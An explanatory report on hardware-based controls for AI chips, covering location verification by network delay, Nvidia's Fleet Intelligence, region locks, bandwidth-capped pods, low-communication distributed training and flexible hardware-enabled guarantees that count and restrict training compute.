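A chip has to be switched on and connected before it can reply. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that the method therefore cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, which is when a smuggler would divert them. Some lawful owners also keep their data centres off the internet for security. Chips also break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. A regulator with a register of chips would notice that some had stopped replying, but it would be normal for a few to do so.

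For silent chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Small samples work well. If an owner has diverted a tenth of a fleet, 30 random requests have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. The deadline is the weak point, because 48 hours is long enough to fly a chip back across most of Asia.

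GPS is an alternative that can be accurate to a few metres, but a receiver calculates its own position from radio signals and then reports it, and civilian GPS signals are unencrypted. IAPS cites a demonstration in which researchers faked them with about $200 of equipment. The signals also penetrate poorly into a data centre full of metal and electrical noise, so the chip would need an outside antenna, which the owner would control.

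Europe's Galileo system now offers signals that a receiver can authenticate, and the memo suggests them as a supplement for sites near borders. Authentication proves that the signal came from a satellite, but not that the antenna is next to the chip, and an owner might record the signal at a permitted site and replay it elsewhere. IAPS raises the same worry about replay even for encrypted military signals. Measuring delay over a satellite link would avoid this, because it times the chip's own reply. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by O'Gara and colleagues, includes satellite networks as a possible route for such exchanges. These networks would suit a data centre without an internet connection, but IAPS knew of no real system that worked that way.

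### How well it works in practice

There is little published evidence on real AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary prototype exists for the H100, but do not say who built it or how accurate it is. Most of the accuracy figures come from locating ordinary computers. The memo cites one study that located machines in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks, and another that did about as well in the United States with 450. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports a CSET estimate that accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km) at best.

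The most informative public trial on AI chips is in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026). Alpay and Alpay rented chips from cloud companies and located them with RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices in known places. For a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, 169 devices got a reply. Alpay and Alpay discarded one device that reported an impossibly short time, apparently because its registered location was wrong. The other 168 placed the chip within 44 km of the data centre the cloud company had claimed, and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. The nearest device had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which meant the chip was at most 79 km from it. An older V100, with fewer devices nearby, was located to within 270 km.

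In another test, a chip supposedly in Sofia sent signals to 48 distant reference points, and 30 replied. The smallest circle of possible locations had a radius of 3,168 km, and the test could not rule out Reykjavik. The difference between these cases came almost entirely from the distance to the nearest reference point.

These results show what a network of landmarks can measure when nobody is cheating. The devices timed replies from the server's network port, so a relay near the devices could have replied in the server's place. Alpay and Alpay also recorded a fingerprint of each chip's memory timings to tie the location to a particular chip, but the timed reply did not include it. They describe their method as suited to cooperative hosts, since an uncooperative host can refuse to run it.

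IAPS estimated in 2024 that "several dozen" landmarks at most would be enough to check that chips were outside restricted countries, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It assumed that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Avellar and Grunewald estimate a higher cost of under $1 million for the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Denser coverage could account for much of the difference. At IAPS's rates, 450 landmarks in the United States alone would cost $0.9 million to $2.9 million a year to run. Either estimate is tiny compared with chipmakers' profits.

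### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia now has a product that does some of this. The Decoder, summarising a Reuters report, describes software that infers the location of a customer's GPUs from their security features and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet-based services. Wccftech reports that it shows which country a chip is operating in. According to TechInformed, Nvidia planned to offer the location feature first on Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation than earlier generations, and was looking at options for older chips.

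Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is mainly a tool for running data centres. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to collect data on the machine and send it to Nvidia's cloud service. The service uses the data to produce an inventory, health checks and alerts, and it checks the chips' integrity through attestation. In December 2025, Nvidia said customers could monitor power use, utilisation, memory bandwidth and the health of the connections between chips, among other things. TechSpot reports that the dashboard also shows where the GPUs physically are.

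That is much more than a location check needs. Burga, a supporter of location verification quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, argues that a delay-based system would reveal nothing about what a customer does with a chip, and not even the chip's exact location. This is true of a system that only exchanges random numbers and signatures, but less true of a service that also reports how hard each chip is working.

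A chip still works if its owner never installs Fleet Intelligence or later removes it. Nvidia described the software in 2025 as opt-in and customer-installed. Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* explains that the agent is free and open source, that administrators install it like other Linux software, and that it only reads data and does not change the server's settings. Nvidia told Wccftech that the software contains no kill switch.

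On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency. Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about half of one per cent of the world's estimated stock of frontier AI chips. Nvidia would also keep sending people to check chips at customers' sites.

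Voltgrid News found that Nvidia had not given a start date for the requirement. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) describes a related report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expects the new measures to matter most to Nvidia's partners in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

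While the software was optional, a chip missing from the dashboard was no cause for suspicion. Once a provider has to enrol its chips, a missing chip is a reason to ask questions. A dummy server with a copied serial number might fool a hurried inspector, but it cannot produce a valid signature. The announcement describes an audit tool, though, and does not mention slowing or stopping a chip. If a provider drops out, Nvidia could presumably respond by refusing to sell it more chips.

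### Locking a chip to a place

A location check limits a chip's use if the chip must pass it to renew its licence. The landmark sends the random number, times the reply, and signs a new licence only if the reply arrives fast enough, so a chip that moves out of range cannot renew. IAPS compares region locks of this kind to printer cartridges that work only in the part of the world where they were sold. In a milder version, a chip that fails the check would keep running but exchange data with other chips more slowly until its owner resolves the problem.

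The landmark has to time the exchange, because if the chip did, its owner could halve the apparent distance by running the chip's clock at half speed.

Usage licences suit location enforcement fairly well. A chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off, so one that is unplugged and shipped abroad arrives with nothing left. With Petrie's firmware design, however, the owner could send spare numbered licences along with it. Embedded off-switches prevent this because nobody can obtain a licence until the chip has powered on at its new site, where it would have to pass a location check before doing any work.

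The lock also stops a chip that no longer responds, without waiting for officials to investigate. This puts lawful owners at risk, because a false alarm could shut down a data centre whose traffic happens to take a long route, whereas in a reporting scheme it would lead only to an email to the owner. The implementation memo would allow automatic throttling only after thorough testing of the system's accuracy and security. Licences that last several days would help, because a chip could fail many checks and still renew its licence with one success before it expired.

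No government requires geofencing, which locks a chip to a place, and the Chip Security Act would not change that. According to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill's text rules out interpreting it as requiring geofencing or a kill switch.

A region lock would also leave one large gap, because it limits where a chip works but not who uses it. A locked chip in Malaysia would run at full speed for a customer in China who rented it over the internet. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department announced a rule on this kind of remote access on 16 November 2026. The rule can apply only to the companies that rent out the chips, since a signed reply to a landmark contains no information about the customer.

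## Can limits on bandwidth keep chips from being joined into a large training cluster?

A bandwidth limit slows the exchange of data between chips, which indirectly limits how many chips an owner can use on the same model. Usage licences and location checks don't limit this number, because they apply to each chip separately.

### Why training needs fast links

Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers divide each model among a group of chips. They run many groups at once, each with a full copy of the model. In every training step, each group processes a different batch of text and calculates an update, which is a small correction to each of the model's parameters (its internal numbers). The groups average their updates and apply the result before starting the next batch. Without this exchange, the copies would become separate models, each trained on only a fraction of the text.

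An update contains one number per parameter, so it is as large as the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta trained mostly in groups of 128 H100s. At two bytes per parameter, each group had to send about 810 GB and receive the same amount every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s in each direction. According to *Agora* (2026), this normally takes identical chips working in lockstep, joined by links that carry hundreds of gigabits a second with delays of a few microseconds.

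Running a finished model needs much less bandwidth than training, because only text goes in and out. The same calculation gives about 85 KB/s for 128 H100s, roughly 1.5 million times less than for training. A cap between the two could stop groups of chips from training together while hardly affecting customers who only run models.

### Full speed inside the pod, a trickle outside

In their 2024 RAND report, Kulp and colleagues proposed selling chips in pods, each called a "fixed set". The manufacturer would authorise the chips in a pod to exchange data at full speed only with one another. The cap on traffic outside the pod needs no renewal, so it would still hold if the authority behind it closed down.

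BIS (2023) asked for public comments on the idea when it tightened its export controls that October. Its example was a product with up to 256 AI chips whose bandwidth to the outside was limited to 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Capping one direction is enough to obstruct training because a pod has to both send its update and receive the average. BIS was considering an exemption from export controls for such products, since they would allow small and medium-sized training but not the largest runs.

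Suppose an owner trains a trillion-parameter model across several pods of 256 chips. At two bytes per parameter, each update is 2 TB. If the whole pod shares 1 GB/s, sending an update takes about 33 minutes. If each chip has its own 1 GB/s, it takes about 8 seconds. BIS's wording applies the limit to the "product or set", so the pod shares it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also sets its limits per pod.

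A shared limit of 1 GB/s would make ordinary training impractically slow. Llama's 810 GB update would take 13.5 minutes to leave the pod, while a normal training step takes 6.2 seconds. At that rate, a 54-day training run would take about 19 years.

The size of the pod matters as much as the speed of its outside link, because an owner can always train inside one pod. At 40 per cent efficiency, 256 H100s would need about three years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The same number of chips from Nvidia's newer GB200 systems would need about 16 months. A limit on the number of chips in a pod therefore allows more computing with each new generation.

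Fixed pods also make repairs awkward. At the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year mentioned earlier, a pod of 256 chips would lose about one a year. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by O'Gara and colleagues, leaves open whether a manufacturer could let owners swap in a new chip without also letting them enlarge the pod.

Chips already in use could have a similar limit, but only if inspectors controlled the network around them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests network equipment with a physical switch between normal speed and about 1 Mb/s. Loading Llama at the lower speed would take 75 days, so each pod would get a period of normal speed about every 48 hours. Inspectors would need cameras, surprise visits and possibly a metal cage around each pod to block radio signals, because a hidden device as fast as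 a 5G phone could carry enough data for some kinds of training.

### Encrypted links between chips

A fixed pod suits a seller who knows in advance how large a customer's cluster should be. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap that works by controlling which chips can read each other's data.

Before two chips exchange data, each checks the other's identity using a signature. They then encrypt their traffic, so any chip without the right key receives only scrambled data. Whoever hands out the keys sets the cap on how many chips can work together. A regulator could raise the cap by sending a signed message, and chips whose cap was lowered would cut back their links.

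Encryption could also be used to prove the size of a cluster without limiting it. Each chip could sign a list of the chips it shares keys with, and an auditor could check that the lists match and that no listed chip shares keys with a chip outside the group. A developer could then show that a training run used 2,000 chips without revealing the model or the data.

The rule has to apply to the whole group of chips. Limiting the number of partners each chip may have would not prevent a large cluster, because a common method of averaging updates passes the data around a ring. Each chip exchanges data with two neighbours, whether the ring has ten chips or ten thousand.

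The H100 already has circuits that encrypt its traffic with the server's main processor. O'Gara and colleagues expect that NVLink, Nvidia's direct link between chips, would need similar circuits. Customers have their own reason to want these circuits, because encryption also stops an intruder from copying a model off the wires.

An owner may be able to escape a bandwidth limit by compromising only a few chips and using them as bridges that carry averaged updates between pods, whereas to escape licensing they must defeat the licence check on every chip. Data could also leave through the server's main processor, so the cap has to cover that route too.

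### Training that rarely communicates

The 33-minute delay assumes that pods exchange a complete update after every step. Newer methods avoid this. In the best-known family, DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then compresses the total change in its weights and sends it to the other pods. The pods then average these changes.

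If the pods training the trillion-parameter model exchange data only every 50 steps and compress it fiftyfold, each pod has to send 40 GB per exchange, which takes 40 seconds at 1 GB/s. If a step takes about six seconds, the pod has five minutes to send the data and can keep computing in the meantime. The cap that made ordinary training impractical would therefore barely slow this kind of training.

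*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes a similar adjustment for Llama. If pods send 100 times less data and send it 100 times less often, each needs about 13 MB/s instead of 131 GB/s. BIS's 1 GB/s is about 75 times that. The gap between training and running a model also shrinks, from a factor of 1.5 million to about 150.

Compression also helps when chips divide up the work in other ways. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports a small experiment in which eight A100s shared the processing of very long texts. Training was more than 20 times slower over 300 Mb/s links than over a 100 Gb/s network. With compression, the slow links did almost as well as the fast network.

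Groups have already trained complete models this way over the internet. The training run for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, synchronised once every 38 minutes, according to Ansari. It used a trillion tokens (pieces of words), which works out at about 6 × 10²² operations. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model in a run where anyone could contribute chips over an ordinary internet connection.

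Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the Covenant run at 4.8 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1. As of May 2026, Covenant was the largest published DiLoCo-type run. Its chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing, and its developers compressed the updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. The resulting model matched Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, with substantially less training text.

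Covenant-72B still took far less compute to train than a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, almost 140 times as many. The Covenant run would have to be about 20 times larger to reach the EU threshold.

### How low a cap would have to be

The main reply to this objection is that training becomes less efficient as the number of separate copies of the model grows. Each copy trains on different text, so its weights move in a slightly different direction, and part of the movement cancels out when the copies are averaged. In Rahman's simulations of small sites training together over 100 Mb/s connections, two sites keep about 80 per cent of the value of their computing, seven keep 60 per cent, 34 keep 37 per cent and 625 keep 15 per cent.

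Those sites each have at most the computing power of 16 H100s, far less than a 256-chip pod. An owner of large pods would need fewer copies for the same work, and so would lose less. If Rahman's 60 per cent held for seven pods of 256 H100s, those 1,792 chips would pass the EU threshold in about nine months. A run of 10²⁶ operations would be far more wasteful, losing about three-quarters of the computing on 101 pods, but it would still finish in about 14 months.

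Rahman also calculated how the speed of each site's connection affects the cost of reaching 10²⁵ useful operations:

| Connection per site | Sites needed | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Mb/s | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |
| 30 Mb/s | 168 | $119 million |
| 100 Mb/s | 34 | $31 million |
| 300 Mb/s | 23 | $19 million |
| 1,000 Mb/s | 16 | $13 million |

The cost rises slowly at first as bandwidth falls, then jumps more than twentyfold between 30 and 10 Mb/s. BIS's proposal of 1 GB/s (8,000 Mb/s) for a pod of 256 H100s is equivalent to 500 Mb/s for each of Rahman's sites, because the pod has 16 times the computing power of one site. That is near the low-cost end of the table.

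Rahman writes that fixed sets would directly block the communication DiLoCo depends on. By these numbers, that is true only if the cap is much lower than the one BIS suggested. Reaching the expensive end of the table would take a cap of about 20 MB/s for a 256-chip pod, 50 times lower than BIS's figure. This conversion is rough, because a larger pod can also hold a larger model and so is more useful to an evader. Still, the result agrees fairly well with the 13 MB/s that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates for half as many chips. A cap of 1 Mb/s per pod would be far below either number and would still leave enough bandwidth to run models.

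All of these estimates rely on large extrapolations. Rahman fitted the simulation to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, then applied it to as many as 250 times more copies. Distributed training methods are also still improving, and lawful developers have a reason to improve them, because training across several data centres means they don't need to find enough electricity in one place. A cap fixed in the hardware has to stay effective as the methods improve, for the chip's whole working life. O'Gara and colleagues expect better distributed training to weaken limits on cluster size more than it weakens licensing or location checks.

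### The slower chips Nvidia sold to China

The United States has tried a mild form of bandwidth limit. In October 2022, it restricted exports to China of chips that were both fast at arithmetic and able to exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions that stayed below 600 GB/s. The A800 was an A100 with its links slowed from 600 GB/s to 400, and the H800 was an H100 with its links slowed from 900 GB/s to about 400. Both kept their full speed at the arithmetic used in AI.

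The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. V3 was among the strongest openly available models of its time. Rahman puts the training run at 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about seven times the size of Covenant-72B's.

By then, the US government had already abandoned the approach. In its October 2023 rule, BIS wrote that chips below its earlier limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the rule dropped link speed as a criterion and added performance density, partly to counter workarounds. BIS also asked about fixed sets in that rule.

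The H800 is good evidence that halving the speed of a chip's links does little to prevent large training runs. It is weaker evidence against fixed sets of chips, because those would be a far stricter limit. In a 256-chip pod sharing 1 GB/s, each chip's share of the outside connection is about 4 MB/s, roughly 100,000 times less than an H800 could exchange with its neighbours. The H800 also had no restriction on which chips it could connect to, so DeepSeek could link any number of them.

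Link speed returned as a criterion in April 2025. According to a filing by Nvidia, the US government began requiring a licence to sell the H20, a slower chip Nvidia had designed for China, in that market. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip reads its own memory), its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. When BIS (2026) allowed case-by-case approval for chips such as Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, it based the thresholds on processing power and memory bandwidth, leaving out interconnect bandwidth. Some policy proposals would bring back limits on communication by rewarding sellers who adopt them. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would exempt chips with security features from new restrictions, and lists fixed sets among the features that could qualify.

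### Work that fits inside one pod

A pod large enough to be commercially useful can run almost any model by itself. According to Rahman's hardware list, 256 H100s together have about 20 TB of memory, enough for a model with ten trillion parameters at two bytes each. Only the text of questions and answers has to enter or leave the pod.

Much smaller pods would also restrict running models. Llama 3.1 405B does not fit on eight H100s at two bytes per parameter, so an owner with pods of four chips would have to split it across several pods, which would exchange far more data than text alone. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) gives an idea of how much. If one site processes the prompt and another generates the answer, the first has to send its working memory to the second, which for one 70-billion-parameter design can fill a 100 Gb/s link at little more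 than one request a second. But pods of four chips would make ordinary commercial use slow and expensive, so a government that wanted companies to buy these chips would probably not choose pods that small.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and learning from its scores, also divides well among pods. Generating the attempts only requires running the model, and it often takes most of the computing. Many pods can generate attempts separately and send them as text to one pod that calculates the updates. That pod then has to send the updated model back to the others, which takes 33 minutes for a 2 TB model at 1 GB/s, or less if the owner compresses the changes. Rahman treats reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples) as easier to spread out than the original training run.

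A single pod may be able to exceed a compute limit without exchanging updates with other pods. One treaty proposal that Rahman discusses would ban fine-tuning runs above 10²³ operations and training runs above 10²⁴. At 40 per cent efficiency, a pod of 256 H100s could pass the fine-tuning limit in 11 days and the training limit in under four months.

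## How could a chip check rules that are written after it is sold?

Licences, region locks and fixed pods each build one kind of limit into the hardware. A bandwidth limit, for example, doesn't restrict work that fits inside one pod, and a government that discovers this after the sale cannot add a new rule to the chips. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) instead build in a small general-purpose computer that runs the rules as software, which authorised parties can later replace. The first rule might cap the operations in a training run, and a later one might also require safety tests before a finished model can leave the chips.

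David "Davidad" Dalrymple developed the original idea. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) turned it into an engineering proposal. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, then commissioned a longer three-part study, dated April 2025.

### A second processor in the chip's path

The design puts the AI chip and its guarantee processor in a secure enclosure, a casing that detects intrusion and responds, for instance by wiping their keys or permanently disabling the AI chip.

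The guarantee processor is separate because outsiders would struggle to audit an AI chip, which has tens of billions of transistors and a secret design. A much smaller processor with a published design is easier to inspect. It needs a clock that the owner cannot interfere with, hardware for checking signatures, and enough memory for months of records. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would also like it to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so it can spot-check the AI chip's arithmetic.

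The strongest proposed arrangement is an interlock, in which everything that enters or leaves the AI chip has to pass through a component that the guarantee processor controls. Suppose chip 4471 is helping to train a model and needs data from chip 4472. Chip 4472's interlock encrypts the data so that only approved chips can read it, and attaches a record of the work that produced the data. Chip 4471's interlock decrypts the data, confirms that it came unaltered from another guarantee processor, and reads the record.

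If the rules allow the next step, the interlock passes the data to the AI chip, which does the calculation. The result goes back through the interlock, which adds the new work to the record, encrypts the result and the record, and sends them to the chips that need them next. If the step would break a rule, the interlock withholds the data, so the AI chip can't do the calculation.

This arrangement requires little knowledge of the AI chip's internal design, so engineers could adapt it to chips from different makers. The price is that the interlock has to keep up with the chip's traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 simple operations. An H100's direct links to other chips carry 900 GB/s, and the chip can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so the share of its capacity that encryption would use is

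900 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3 per cent.

Encrypting everything that moves between the chip and its own memory would take about 11 per cent, compared with about 0.5 per cent for encrypting only the slower connection to the server and the wider network. An interlock further from the chip therefore uses fewer resources but has access to less of the data.

Ansari says the published work does not address how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through a guarantee processor. The 3 per cent figure covers only part of that slowdown, because it leaves out the time spent reading records and checking rules. Ansari also notes that one guarded processor is easier to protect than thousands of security blocks spread across a chip, but that an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole mechanism.

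### Where to put the guarantee processor

Petrie and Aarne compare several ways of adding a guarantee processor. The table gives their judgements, which are mostly qualitative because they have no unit prices for each version.

| Version | Security | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into new AI chips | Strongest, because the signals stay inside the chip | A redesign of every leading chip, with the maker's help | About 4 to 8 years |
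| Added to existing chips or servers | Easier to detach, so it depends more on the enclosure | Extra parts, but no new AI chip | 2 to 4 years if the parts fit easily |
| Network card | Sees traffic between servers, but not direct links between chips | Replaces a card that servers already contain | 2 to 4 years if the card fits easily |
| Firmware only | Limited to the protection that the chip already has | No new parts, but the maker must sign the update | Among the shortest |

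Petrie and Aarne guess that chipmakers would need one to four years to add built-in hardware to all the leading designs. Using Epoch AI's data, they estimate that older chips would then still matter for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total delay would be 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturers begin.

They favour the network card for outside developers. It connects a server to the rest of the data centre, and Amazon already uses its own card in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, so replacing the card does not require a new AI chip. Modern cards also have their own processors and encryption circuits, and Nvidia's ConnectX-8 handles 800 Gb/s.

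The card cannot monitor all the traffic, however, because the 72 chips in one of those racks exchange data over Nvidia's direct links, which bypass it. The card could count what enters and leaves the rack, but to learn what each chip is doing it would have to read the chips' memory over the server's internal connections. Petrie and Aarne warn that a skilled owner might fake those readings and that, when they wrote, Nvidia's confidential-computing mode blocked other companies' devices from reading the memory this way.

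A single enclosure around the whole rack would keep the owner away from the direct links, but it would make repairs harder. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused 78 per cent of the unexpected ones. If technicians cannot open the enclosure, the rack needs spare chips inside.

Software alone is quicker still. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have been working on signed records of how a model was trained, using security features that processors already have. But a developer who wants to break a rule can run other software that keeps no records.

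Petrie and Aarne suggest that owners would tolerate a price of 1 to 2 per cent of the data centre's cost in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 per cent if high-level leaders wanted the system.

### Counting operations across thousands of chips

A licence meter counts the work of one chip, but legal thresholds apply to a whole training run. Petrie and Aarne use this problem as their worked example. At the start, each chip switches off and on again to clear its memory. Its interlock then creates a new random session number and a record of that session's operations, which starts at zero and rises as the chip works.

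Whenever a chip sends data, its interlock sends the whole record with it. The receiving interlock adds any sessions missing from its own record, and where both records list the same session, it keeps the higher figure. The total for any piece of data is the sum of all the entries in its record.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B's total would be 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's record is "A: 2,000, B: 1,000", which adds up to the correct 3,000. If A then does 500 more, its entry rises to 2,500. When B next receives A's record, it replaces the old 2,000 with 2,500 rather than adding the two, because a session's count only rises and the higher figure includes the lower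 one.

Each entry in a record needs about 28 bytes, so a record covering a million chips takes roughly 30 MB, a small addition to the gigabytes that chips exchange during training. A chip may keep working while it sends a long message, which would make the attached record undercount its work. The interlock therefore adds an allowance for work done during sending and stops the message if the chip exceeds it.

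When the finished model leaves the chips, the guarantee processor can sign a certificate that contains a digital fingerprint of the model and the number of operations used to train it. The owner can give a regulator a simplified version, such as "fewer than 10²⁵ operations went into the model with this fingerprint", without revealing how the training worked. The detailed record stays available, so if the owner later continues the training on other chips, the count resumes from the old total.

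An interlock can use the same record to enforce a limit. Before its chip combines results from several others, the interlock can add up their entries and block the step if the total would exceed the limit. The 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues suggests that trusted owners could get licences for a higher limit.

Petrie and colleagues extend the idea to proving that a developer has trained no model above a threshold. The developer could do this by producing records for all its jobs, including idle time, and showing that they add up to the full capacity of its chips. Any large secret run on those chips would leave a gap in the total.

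The scheme assumes that each interlock can measure how much work its chip has done. The measurement could come from the chip's counters, the programs sent to the chip or its power use, but the owner has a reason to distort all of these. The count also leaves out work that never contributes to a message, such as failed attempts at generating practice answers for a model.

Outside data is a harder problem, because an owner could train a model up to the limit, save it, restart the chips to reset the count to zero, and load the half-trained model as "training data". Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could check samples of incoming data, or that the interlock could accept only data that had existed for a set time. The owner could prove the data's age by posting a fingerprint of it on a public blockchain in advance.

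As an example, they take a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a delay of three months, and calculate that reaching 10²⁷ in ten stages would take at least 30 months. Ten stages need only nine handovers, so the delays add up to 27 months, which is still a large slowdown.

Petrie and Aarne think a delay of seconds might be enough to counter an owner who splits one run into several parallel ones. That now looks doubtful, since a few seconds' delay would hardly affect a run that synchronises as rarely as INTELLECT-1 did. The proposal also has interlocks log how much unexplained data enters, which is a better defence because even compressed updates to a large model add up to a noticeable amount.

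An owner might also train several smaller models separately, each under the limit, and combine them into one system. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the chips could not easily detect this. They expect such a system to be weaker than one model trained with the same total compute, so they suggest lowering the thresholds to compensate.

### Rules that need more than a count

Many possible rules concern the kind of work a chip does. In the recorded talk *flexHEG*, Davidad gives the examples of requiring safety tests for large runs, reinforcement learning, or training on biological sequences. The chips could keep a model encrypted until it passes those tests.

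To check rules like these, the guarantee processor needs information about what a calculation is for as well as how big it is. In one method, called compute-graph declaration, the developer declares a compute graph, which lists every step in a job, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers or sending a block to another chip, and shows which steps use the results of others. The guarantee processor confirms that the chip carries out these steps and checks the list against the rules.

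The processor can confirm a step by repeating a small, random part of the calculation and comparing the answers. If it rechecks half a per cent of the results, roughly what one of Blackwell's 192 computing units could handle, an owner who falsifies 1,000 results has a 99.3 per cent chance of being caught at least once. This works only if the processor sees the chip's real memory. Petrie and Aarne leave open how hard it would be for an owner to show it fake contents while the chip did something else.

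A developer can declare the whole graph in advance or one step at a time. Advance declaration lets the guarantee processor reject a job before it starts, but it doesn't suit models whose next step depends on the data. Many large models work this way, sending each piece of text to only a few of their specialised parts. Declaring each step as it happens suits these models, but the processor can then detect a violation only once it is under way.

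The lists of declarations would also be very large. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would produce about 10 KB of them a second. For 100,000 chips, that is 1 GB a second, or nearly 5 million GB over a 54-day run. No single guarantee processor could store or check it all, so many would have to share the work and pass on summaries. A compact summary exists for the operation count, but nobody has worked out equally compact ones for most other rules.

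Another method is to allow access to the chip only through an approved software framework, a toolkit like PyTorch that developers already use to write training programs. Developers could be asked to state the size of the model at the start, or the framework could leave out the commands needed for forbidden work. This makes checking much easier, but gives developers less freedom in how they write their programs. Existing frameworks are also large and were not designed to resist a hostile user, so adapting one could introduce security flaws.

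The guarantee processor could instead judge what kind of job an ordinary program is doing from patterns such as its power use and the traffic between chips. Developers would not have to change anything, but the judgement would sometimes be wrong. An owner who did not mind being caught could also keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passed. Petrie and Aarne see more value in this method against an owner who fears discovery, because running an improved classifier on old logs could reveal violations that the first one missed.

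None of these methods can tell whether somebody will use a result to repair a security hole or to exploit it.

### Changing the rules

The guarantee processor accepts new rules much as a phone accepts a software update, by checking a signature, except that several parties have to sign. The processor stores the public keys of, say, seven governments and installs an update only if at least five of them have signed it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that small changes, such as moving a threshold within an agreed range, could need fewer signatures than a new version of the whole system. An update can also change the list of signers, so one country or a small group could start the system and admit others later.

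An owner could avoid a stricter rule by never installing it. Periodic licences prevent this by specifying the oldest version of the rules that the chip may use, so a chip with outdated rules stops when its current licence runs out. The 2024 report gives three months as an example interval. In that time, a fleet of 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent efficiency could do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations under the old rules. Davidad wants updates to be possible as often as every 10 minutes so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. For isolated data centres, he suggests a data diode, a connection that physically lets data in but not out.

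Forced updates give the signers power over chip owners. If an update needs signatures from five of seven governments, any three can block a new restriction. If licences need the same five signatures, any three can also stop every chip by refusing to renew its licence.

The 2024 report therefore suggests a permanent baseline of rules that every chip will always accept. The baseline might, for example, allow any job on a small enough cluster. An owner who objected to an update could return to the baseline and carry on with limited work. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights.

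Choosing the baseline is difficult. If it is too generous, owners will use it to escape later rules, but if it is too strict, it protects nobody. If it contains a security flaw, the signers cannot force owners to install a repair, because owners can always go back to the flawed version.

Owners could also lock their chips to a set of rules for a fixed period. In the scheme Petrie and colleagues describe, an owner cannot undo this choice and can prove to others that it has made it. Rivals could make matching commitments and renew them well before they expire, so that a refusal to renew would serve as a warning.

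Davidad's specification goes further and requires the device to protect the confidentiality and integrity of the owner's data, so that nobody else can read or alter it, whatever later updates contain. The device can't fully protect availability, the third usual aim of information security, which means that nobody can stop the owner from using the data. Its purpose is to let authorities block some computations, even when the owner has covert help from a foreign government. But authorities may do so only under policies they have disclosed, with no secret way to shut an owner down. Davidad also wants updates to be able to rule out certain future policies permanently.

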